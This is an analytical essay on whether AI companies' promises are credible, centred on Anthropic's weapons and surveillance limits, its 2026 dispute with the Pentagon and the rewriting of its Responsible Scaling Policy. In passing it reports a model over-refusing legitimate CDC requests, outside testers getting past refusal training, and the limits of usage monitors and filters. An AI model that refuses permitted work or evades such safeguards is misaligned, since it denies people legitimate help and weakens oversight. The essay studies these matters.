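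The advantage is fairly narrow, however, because the checkable condition is more credible only when *g* is between 5 and 6. If *g* is 5 or less, the ban holds even after the system is ready. If *g* is more than 6, neither limit holds even before the system is ready. The width of the range equals *L*, the company's loss from selling an unready system. If *L* were 3 instead of 1, the range would run from 5 to 8.

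*L* covers only the company's own losses. The harm a faulty weapon does to people affects the company's decision only if the company cares about them or someone makes it pay for the harm.

The vague condition leaves the penalty for breaking a promise unchanged, but the company will probably never face it. For the promise to hold at *g* = 5.5, *q* would have to be at least 0.9, or *K* would have to rise from 5 to 45. Even an 80 percent chance of detection would be too low, since 1 + 4 is only 5. Writing a better test may be easier than making a company's reputation nine times as valuable.

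In the table, the company's resolve fails when *g* rises to 8, and it breaks the checkable condition even though everyone can see that the system is not ready. The vague condition fails at 5.5, but the company can use the vagueness to claim dishonestly that it still kept its promise.

So far the company has known whether its system is ready, but in practice it may be unsure. It then matters whether outsiders can check before the sale or only afterwards, when the weapon fails in use. Suppose they can check only afterwards, but are certain to find out then. If the company thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the system is unready, its expected loss from selling is 90 percent of 6, or 5.4. That is less than 5.5, so it sells. A condition that looks perfectly checkable would fail once the company saw about a one in ten chance that the system was ready.

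The pressure can also return. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that *g* will exceed 6, and the years are independent, a checkable condition has a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years. A rival that agrees to supply the weapons could strengthen or weaken the promise. The customer then needs the company less and may offer less, which lowers *g*. But the company's managers may tell themselves that their refusal no longer prevents any harm, which lowers the part of *L* that comes from conscience.

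Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. In this model, that means a high *q*. They also suggested that Congress could require a two-year delay before changes to economic rules take effect. A similar delay would reduce an AI company's temptation, because a customer who wants a weapon this year will not pay much for permission that starts in two years.

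### When a limit should give way

All three limits fail at *g* = 8, which is not necessarily bad. If *g* is high because an ally is about to lose a war, and an imperfect weapon would be better than none, many people would want the limit to fail.

*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) analyzes a similar problem in central banking. A government can keep inflation low by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but that banker will do too little to protect output when a shock hits the economy. In Lohmann's design, the government can dismiss the banker, but doing so also harms the government. The banker can therefore be strict in ordinary times, when dismissal would do the government more harm than good, but gives way in an extreme shock to avoid dismissal.

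*K* can work like the cost of dismissal. Suppose *g* is usually 3 and reaches 8 only in an emergency. The checkable condition then holds in ordinary years but not in the emergency. People may find that easier to believe than a promise with no exceptions, because few would expect a company to keep such a promise through a major war.

The comparison fails because an AI company may want an exception for reasons other than an emergency. Lohmann's policymaker cares about the whole economy, so its willingness to incur the cost of an override is a sign that the emergency is real. An AI company's *g* also rises when its investors want more revenue or a customer threatens to blacklist it. A cost of 5 therefore stops only weak pressure, whether or not the pressure is justified.

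*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) looks for the best rule for someone who has useful private information but also a known temptation. Its example is a person saving for retirement who knows that he will later be tempted to overspend, but also that he may have a good reason to spend, such as an illness. If an outsider could verify the reason, a contract could allow extra spending only when it was justified, and the saver would lose nothing by committing himself. A checkable readiness condition has the same advantage.

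If only the saver knows his reasons for spending, he has to give up either some protection from temptation or some freedom to respond to real needs. Amador and colleagues found that, under certain conditions on how needs vary, the best rule is to set a minimum level of savings and let people choose freely above it. The people who most want to spend all save exactly the minimum. The rule gives them no further discretion because a tempted person would use it to spend more than even the greatest need could justify.

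How much discretion to leave a saver depends on how strong his temptation to spend is compared with how much his needs vary. Suppose that spending now deserves a weight of 0.8 in an ordinary year and 1.2 in a year of illness, compared with a weight of 1 on saving. If temptation halves the weight he puts on saving, he will act in an ordinary year as though spending deserved 1.6. He will then want to spend more when healthy than a prudent person would when ill, so he would claim to be ill every year. If he cannot throw money away, the best rule allows him the same spending in both kinds of year. If temptation took only a tenth off the weight on saving, the ordinary-year figure would be about 0.9, and it would make sense to leave him some choice.

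Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of these results. They showed that the best arrangement can include deliberately wasting money, even when there are only two levels of need. For example, a fee for withdrawing savings early leaves the saver poorer, but it discourages people from claiming a need they don't have.

An AI company resembles the saver because it knows more about its model than outsiders do and is usually tempted to sell. The comparison suggests requiring a minimum amount of evidence before the company may declare a system ready, while leaving it free to demand more. Amodei's statement sets no minimum, so Anthropic can require as little or as much evidence as it likes. If a company would be more eager to sell an unready system than an impartial judge would be to approve a ready one, its opinion is useless as a test of readiness, and the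 minimum is the only safeguard.

A customer might suspect the opposite bias, that the company dislikes weapons work and will keep raising the standard. That customer would also want the standard to have a maximum, a level of evidence at which the company would have to accept the system as ready.

### What it costs to be seen backing down

The value of 5 for *K* was an assumption. Political scientists have tried to measure a similar cost for national leaders, called an audience cost, which is the support or trust that a promisor loses by publicly backing down. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modeled an international crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. Leaders who are bluffing should therefore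 give up early, so a leader who carries on is probably serious.

By this reasoning, Anthropic made its refusal more credible each time it repeated it in an interview or a court filing. But audience costs depend on an audience that can see the retreat and act together to punish it. A president faces voters, while a company faces staff, customers and investors, some of whom may want it to back down.

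Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, looked for direct evidence with experiments in opinion surveys. People read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In some versions the US president said the United States would stay out, and it did, while in others the president threatened to use force and then backed down. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, its motive and power, the American interests at stake, and how far the president escalated before backing down. Approval was 16 points lower after an empty threat than after staying out, and the penalty grew the further the president had escalated.

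Unlike a threat, which is a promise to act, the weapons line is a refusal to act. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) added a similar case in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, in which a president promises to stay out of a war and then enters it. They recruited 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014 and randomly gave each person one of six versions of the story. In two versions, the president changed course after receiving new information about American interests, and military experts agreed with the change.

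| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval if new information prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will stay out" | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| "We will stay out" | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |
| Threatened to send troops | Sent troops | 53% | – |
| Threatened to send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |

Levy and colleagues compared presidents who ended up doing the same thing, to separate the penalty for inconsistency from people's opinion of the war. Presidents who stayed out scored 22 points lower if they had first made a threat, while those who sent troops scored 12 points lower if they had first promised to stay out. People seem to punish a president for breaking a promise to stay out, but less than for failing to carry out a threat.

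The researchers suggest one explanation is that the threat specified what would trigger action, so anyone could see that the president had not followed through, while the promise to stay out had no stated conditions. People may have understood the promise as "at this time", in which case sending troops later was not a clear breach. Readers could easily understand a "not until" limit such as Amodei's refusal in the same way, since he wrote that the two uses should not be in the contracts "now".

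New information made an even bigger difference, reducing the 12-point penalty for entering the war to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A president who backed down from a threat because of new information was 14 points more popular than one who had never made the threat. An earlier experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), who later worked on the Pentagon's autonomy directive, had pointed the same way. Levy and colleagues report that 33 percent of people in that experiment approved of a president who stayed out from the start, and 39 percent approved of one who made a threat and then backed down because of new information. That gap was not statistically significant, so the result is better evidence that the explanation reduces the penalty than that it makes a president more popular.

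*Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) found that a president also faces a smaller penalty for retreating if he says the retreat is in America's interest.

These findings matter for readiness conditions because "the technology is now ready" is a claim of new information. If the claim is true, the company deserves no penalty, but a company that is lying will give the same explanation. If the public believed it as readily as people believed the story in the survey, *K* might shrink by about five-sixths, from 5 to 0.8. With an *L* of 1, the company would then lose only 1.8 by making a false declaration, far less than a gain of 5.5.

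The surveys probably exaggerate how easily a real company could escape the penalty for breaking a promise. Respondents read, as fact, that the president had new information and that experts agreed with him. Journalists, rivals and perhaps a company's own engineers might dispute its announcement. When Levy and colleagues tested new information and expert agreement separately, each reduced the penalty, new information slightly more. A company would therefore gain something from experts who agreed with it even if its test results were secret.

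An experiment can also find a real penalty that is too small to change anyone's decision. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz had not compared the audience cost with the political cost of going to war. Their own survey experiments measured approval after every outcome, including war, and found that a leader's rhetoric alone could change the size of the penalty. Similarly, *K* can deter a company from breaking its promise only if it is larger than what the company would gain by giving in.

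Evidence for audience costs is weaker in real crises than in surveys. Political scientists who searched crises since 1945 found hardly any in which these costs clearly mattered. Leaders avoid threats that would commit them unambiguously, and voters tend to care more about the policy than about whether the leader is consistent. Both points could apply to AI companies. A careful company will leave itself room to reinterpret its limits, and many customers will judge a weapons contract by whether they approve of the weapons.

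### How users and staff reacted in 2026

OpenAI experienced something close to an audience cost in early 2026. After publicly supporting Anthropic's red lines, it reached its own agreement with the department within hours of Defense Secretary Hegseth announcing that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and that a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in the App Store. At least one senior OpenAI employee resigned. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and by 2 March he had announced amendments.

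Tillipman, who studies government procurement law, attributes the amendments to this backlash and not to any formal legal review. The timing supports her, since the changes came only a few days after the agreement. But users and staff did not make OpenAI give up the contract, and the department had to accept the new terms, so the episode shows what an audience can achieve when the customer is also willing to compromise.

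They also got more on surveillance than on weapons, since OpenAI left the weapons clause unchanged. Perhaps the department refused to change that clause, or perhaps American users cared more about a use that might affect them. Users may also have been less likely to notice the gap in the weapons clause, and so to punish OpenAI for it, because few would have looked up the department policy on which the clause depends.

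Google's staff had less success. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that nearly 600 employees signed an open letter when news of Google's likely agreement with the department leaked, and that the number later reached about 1,000. Google went ahead with the agreement and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. In 2018, by contrast, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, after thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned.

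One reason for the difference may be that Google had already withdrawn the pledge it made after the Maven protest not to develop AI for weapons. It removed the pledge in February 2025, so the employees who protested in 2026 could object to the policy but could not accuse Google of breaking a current promise. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Their acceptance weakens the threat of a boycott, because a customer who leaves Google has fewer suppliers to choose from.

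Staff had also lost some of their ability to act together. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power, and that managers hoped AI might replace some engineers. She said Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protest. A Google DeepMind researcher said some colleagues had not heard of the new letter or the deal.

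These two cases do not show how large *K* would be for Anthropic. Its refusal is much better known than anything its rivals promised, so an open reversal would probably hurt it more than the new contract hurt Google. Neither case tested how an audience responds when a company falsely declares a weapon ready. Ordinary users could not evaluate such a declaration, but some of the company's engineers would have seen the test results, so *q* might be close to 1 for them even if it were only 0.1 for the public. A readiness condition therefore depends particularly on employees who can recognize a false declaration and are secure enough to object to it.

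## How the Anthropic and Pentagon dispute tested the line

In 2026 the Department of War, a customer, put much more pressure on Anthropic than the company's users or staff did. The department had used Claude for about a year under terms that ruled out both disputed uses, then asked for new terms. Such requests are ordinary in business, but they can endanger a promise once one side depends on the relationship and the other knows it.

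### Hold-up

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described the danger in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). In their example, a publisher rents a printing press for $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs, including the press itself. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the publisher can demand a lower rent, and the owner is better off accepting anything above $3,500 than losing the publisher. The publisher can therefore keep almost $2,000 a day that it had agreed to pay, a tactic economists call hold-up.

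The owner of the press can do the same thing by threatening to stop work unless the rent goes up, because a newspaper that has to print tonight has no time to find another press. Klein and colleagues thought this was why newspapers usually own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait, usually do not.

A threat to leave also has to be believable. In Hart and Moore's 1988 model of renegotiation, a threat changes the price only if the party making it would be better off leaving than accepting the existing terms. Suppose a contract sets a price of $10 million for software that costs the seller $5 million to supply. If the software turns out to be worth only $8 million to the buyer, the buyer will refuse to pay $10 million, and the seller will cut the price to $8 million to save the sale. If it is worth $12 million, the buyer can threaten to leave, but the seller knows the buyer would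 rather pay than go without, so the price stays at $10 million.

In both accounts, the side that would lose less from ending the agreement can reopen its terms. The department would lose less if rival companies were ready to supply it, and more if its forces had come to rely on Claude.

### From the first agreement to the ultimatum

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history, most of which is undisputed. The department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's usage policy for the department prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Both sides had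 therefore invested in a relationship that included these limits.

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy in an AI strategy memo, telling officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Tillipman notes that he also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". That instruction could cover a model's built-in safety features as well as contract terms.

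Hegseth's main argument was that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. This is a serious objection to any readiness condition because it can hold even if the technology isn't ready.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would stop it from working with anyone affiliated with the department and designate it a supply-chain risk, which excludes a company from sensitive defense work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude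 without restrictions.

If the department had only switched suppliers, Anthropic would have lost at most about $100 million a year under the July agreement. Anthropic later estimated that the full penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even if that meant only $2 billion, the threat made refusing about 20 times as expensive as losing the agreement. A publisher bargaining over a printing press can't impose penalties like these, so the economic models understate the pressure a government can put on a supplier.

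The two threats also rested on opposite claims. One was based on Anthropic being a danger to national security, and the other on Claude being essential to it. But the threats were consistent as bargaining tactics because both made refusal less attractive, and the Defense Production Act might even have made refusal impossible.

### Which terms Anthropic would relax

Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its restrictions by the time Amodei refused on 26 February. Its policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

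Anthropic may also have considered exceptions to the two remaining limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception. Michael regarded this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations, while the district court described it as an offer to allow exceptions. Both descriptions are fair, because exceptions would loosen the limits, but a commander might have to ask for one during an attack, and the company could refuse.

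Less is certain about the final days. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, relies partly on private sources and strongly favors Anthropic. By this account, Anthropic made a late offer to let the department use Claude on intelligence gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as long as Claude did not have to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. The department was willing to drop most uses of the qualifier "as appropriate", but it insisted that Claude analyze that data. The blogger also thought the two sides had probably found acceptable wording on autonomous weapons.

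If this is right, surveillance was the final obstacle, and the weapons line faced less pressure than the public argument suggested. Michael's 4 March email to Amodei fits this account. He included new contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here", although Hegseth had signed the formal designation the day before.

There are reasons to be cautious, though. In the same post, thezvi says Anthropic's engineers could monitor the military's queries, which conflicts with unrebutted evidence in court. Outsiders also don't know what the wording on weapons was. It might have been a firm limit, or vague enough for each side to read it in its own way.

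### The break

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

OpenAI's agreement with the department followed within hours. According to thezvi, the two had begun negotiating on Wednesday, 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum and the day before Amodei's public refusal. The department was therefore negotiating with another supplier while it was still pressing Anthropic.

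But the signed contract did not yet give the department a working replacement. According to thezvi, Claude Gov was then the only large language model running successfully on the department's classified networks. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become very dependent on Claude, and that if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was available.

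Replacing Claude took months. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified work in June. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the move was nearly complete by September, about seven months after the order.

During those months Anthropic could have threatened to make the transition difficult, but Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. His offers gave up some bargaining power and supported his claim that Anthropic was not trying to control military operations.

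The department still had a reasonable worry that organizing its operations around one company's model would expose it to that company's future demands, however polite the company was at the time. Military reliance on Claude therefore strengthened Anthropic's position while it lasted, but also gave the department a reason to end that reliance.

A supplier can also regain bargaining power with a better product. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei discussed "opportunities for collaboration" with senior White House officials. News reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun to deploy Mythos. Yet the department kept its ban on Anthropic. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior official reaffirmed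 the ban in September, after the commerce secretary's comments had put it in doubt. The government wanted Anthropic's technology for some purposes but would not accept its terms for others.

### Two rulings about one refusal

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California temporarily blocked one designation, along with the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other. It described the stakes for Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. It also did not want judges to manage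 how the military obtained AI during a war.

The final rulings also reached opposite results. The table compares them, using Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) for the appeals court's opinion.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
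| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law is aimed at covert, hostile acts | No |
| Court's view of why the department acted | Anthropic criticized the government in public | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

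Lin found little support for the first designation. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it had no means of doing so, and instead cited the risk that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public statements. She did not require the department to keep buying Claude, and said it could choose another vendor.

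The appeals court accepted the government's concern about future versions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new model, and that the department cannot keep using old models forever. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought they were irrelevant under the 2018 law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She would have limited the law to deliberately deceptive or subversive acts, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

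The two courts' explanations have different consequences for other suppliers. If Lin was right about the motive, publicity provoked the punishment, and Anthropic might have avoided the worst penalties by refusing quietly. Publicity usually makes a promise more credible, but other companies might then keep their limits private, and the public could not hold them to those limits. If Katsas was right, refusing the term was enough to bring the punishment, so silence would not have helped.

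Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of former officials supported the request and said the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, DefenseScoop, October 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in effect until the court acts.

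### What a supplier can do about a breach

If the department had accepted the weapons limit and later broken it, Anthropic could have claimed damages, ended the contract or tried to block the use by technical means.

A claim for money would come too late to prevent harm. In most federal contracts, a company in a dispute with the government has to keep working and seek payment afterwards, which can take months or years. Tillipman explains that Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a flexible arrangement outside the usual rules, so its remedies depend on what the parties wrote into it. The amount could also be small. Damages normally compensate the company for its own loss, and if a drone running Claude killed the wrong people, the victims would bear most of the loss.

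Ending the contract is a stronger remedy, but Anthropic would have to withdraw Claude from intelligence and planning work to stop one use it opposes. It might also be unable to withdraw Claude if the government used its powers to keep the model. Trump had already threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out.

Anthropic also faces a practical obstacle. Part of the military uses Claude through Maven, a targeting and intelligence system made by the software company Palantir, so some of Anthropic's rights depend on its contract with Palantir. According to evidence that the district court accepted, Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems.

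Technical control is the only one of these remedies that can stop a breach before it happens. A company that hosts its model in the cloud can keep access to it and run filters that block forbidden requests. OpenAI says its agreement gives it this control. But the agreement also permits all lawful purposes, and Tillipman asks which term would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped its models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". If so, OpenAI can keep its filters only while it has enough bargaining power. Altman expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want".

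Filters also have trouble recognizing the forbidden use. A request to identify vehicles in a photograph may look the same whether an officer will check the answer or a drone will act on it. Training the model to refuse has the same weakness and can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Outside testers have also often obtained answers that developers had trained their models to refuse, so refusals cannot reliably stop a determined user.

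Claude Gov had weaker controls than those OpenAI describes. Its monitor gave each request a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The district court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

This weakness helped Anthropic in front of Lin, because a company that cannot interfere with a deployed model is an unlikely saboteur. But in the appeals court, even its ability to shape the next version through training counted against it. A supplier with real technical control could better enforce its limit, but under that court's reasoning it would also be easier to exclude as a supply-chain risk.

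### Whether Anthropic would notice

None of these remedies helps a supplier that does not know about the breach. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, and the war with Iran showed how little it may learn afterwards. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in that war through Maven. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. In June 2026, The Next Web reported that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

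If a human made the decision, the strike did not cross the weapons line, even if Claude had proposed the target. But Anthropic would have to take the department's word that a human did. Even a complete record of Claude's answers would not show whether an officer studied each one, approved it in a few seconds or never saw it.

Anthropic could ask, but asking has counted against it. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, the media reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology. Bot Mutiny says the company suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use. Michael nevertheless cited the episode as one reason he considered the company a risk, writing that it raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software.

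A military has good reason to dislike such questions in the middle of an operation. But if it treats them as evidence of disloyalty, suppliers will ask fewer of them and will be more likely to learn about a breach from a journalist than from their customer.

### Pressure without an argument about readiness

Anthropic kept refusing even though it had good reason to expect severe losses. More than 100 business customers contacted it about the government's actions, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The actual losses were probably smaller than the billions it had feared. Lin suspended the broadest measures within a month. Government lawyers also told her that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply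 Chain Risk "Designation"*. But Anthropic could not have counted on either development when it refused, so the episode is strong evidence of its resolve.

The dispute is much weaker evidence about how Anthropic would apply the readiness condition, because the company thought Claude was far from ready and the department does not seem to have argued that it was ready. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable and argued for speed, Michael argued for all lawful uses, and the government's lawyers argued about trust. Nobody had to produce a test result or explain how reliable Claude would need to be.

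A harder case would come if a later model narrowly passed the department's tests while Anthropic's own engineers disagreed about whether it was ready. The dispute may have made that case harder still, because declaring the technology ready would let Anthropic seek the department's business again without openly backing down.

Anthropic's refusal on surveillance gives it less reason to declare Claude ready for weapons too early. That refusal does not depend on readiness, and the department wants all lawful uses, so declaring Claude ready for weapons would not be enough to restore the relationship as long as both sides hold their positions.

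## Promises that their maker can rewrite

The Pentagon dispute tested whether Anthropic would give in to a customer. A company can also escape a promise without breaking it, by changing the terms. Suppose a private school's handbook limits classes to 20 pupils, and the school raises the limit to 24 the next year and 28 the year after. No class ever exceeds the current limit, but parents who chose the school for its small classes no longer have them.

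The earlier model of the weapons line can include rewriting. In that model, a company lost 1 by selling an unready system and another 5 if people saw it break its word, so a checkable condition held until the gain from selling passed 6. Now suppose the company can openly rewrite the condition before it sells, and loses only 2 in reputation by doing so because it has technically kept its word. The condition then holds only until the gain passes 3. Raising the penalty for a breach from 5 to 50 would not help, because the company would rewrite the condition instead of breaching it.

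Under the vague condition, a false claim of readiness carried an expected loss of 1.5, so a dishonest company would not need to rewrite its promise. A clearer condition increases that loss, but it also makes the power to amend the promise more important.

### The early versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI, is a well-documented example because Anthropic keeps the old versions online and explains the changes. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Unlike the weapons line, the policy mainly limits what Anthropic may train and release, but Anthropic can rewrite both.

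Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 security, for example, was meant to stop most thieves other than states from stealing a model. If a model needed that protection but did not yet have it, Anthropic would not train another equally capable model and would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". If temporary measures could not make the existing model safe enough, Anthropic would withdraw or delete it.

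The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, propose any changes. The board then approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management. The trust can advise against a change but cannot veto it. It also elects directors, which gives it some indirect influence. But the blogger thezvi concluded from Anthropic's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

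Anthropic changed its policy several times before the major rewrite of 2026. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, because the company had found that rushing made the tests worse. That reason is sensible, but the change also meant that a similar delay would no longer break the policy. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.

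Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all other sophisticated insiders. Anthropic lowered the standard in the same month that it activated its ASL-3 safeguards and had to meet it.

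The company argued that terrorists were more likely to get help with a biological weapon by tricking a widely available model than by having an employee steal it. That may well be right, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company corrected a mistaken standard or removed a requirement it was going to fail.

### What replaced the pause commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. It has amended that version four times, and the current text is *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the stronger safeguards are in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

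It publishes its plans for improving safety in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report, which must explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. If that explanation depends heavily on the risks that other companies create anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

Anthropic still promises to delay its most powerful models in some circumstances, but those circumstances now depend on its competitors. The table shows how the exception for competitors grew. The 2023 wording comes from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI.

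| Period | Anthropic's promise | Effect of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| From September 2023 | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| From October 2024 | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones and so posed a serious risk to the world |
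| Since February 2026 | Delay a "highly capable" model until its safeguards are strong enough, in two situations | The promise applies only if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all rivals with such models have strong safeguards |

These two situations leave a large gap. Suppose a rival is six months behind Anthropic and publishes little about its safeguards. Anthropic has no "clear evidence" that it will keep its lead, and no "strong evidence" that the rival is safe, so it has not promised to delay. Many people would consider this situation the most dangerous, and it is probably also the most common. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but that does not commit it to pausing.

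### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

One of Anthropic's reasons was that its thresholds were ambiguous. It had hoped that reaching one would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it could make only a weak case for action while it was uncertain itself. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and the federal government was prioritizing competitiveness and growth.

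Anthropic also argued that no company could achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which described the highest level of security as "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for that, because quietly reinterpreting the policy would probably have attracted less criticism than openly rewriting it.

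Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Admitting it could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. If this is right, a strict promise can make a company less honest about whether the condition has been met. Karnofsky, who had helped develop if-then commitments, led the rewrite.

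Williams and Freund point out that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, because a footnote to version 2.2 contained the exception for rivals. Critics nevertheless objected that Anthropic had made an unconditional promise depend on how its rivals behaved. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding, and did not correct people who believed this.

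The rewrite also reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if a rival fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them only if its rivals do so or it has a clear lead. To use the old exception, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. Now it may be able to avoid a delay simply because a rival has said nothing about its safeguards.

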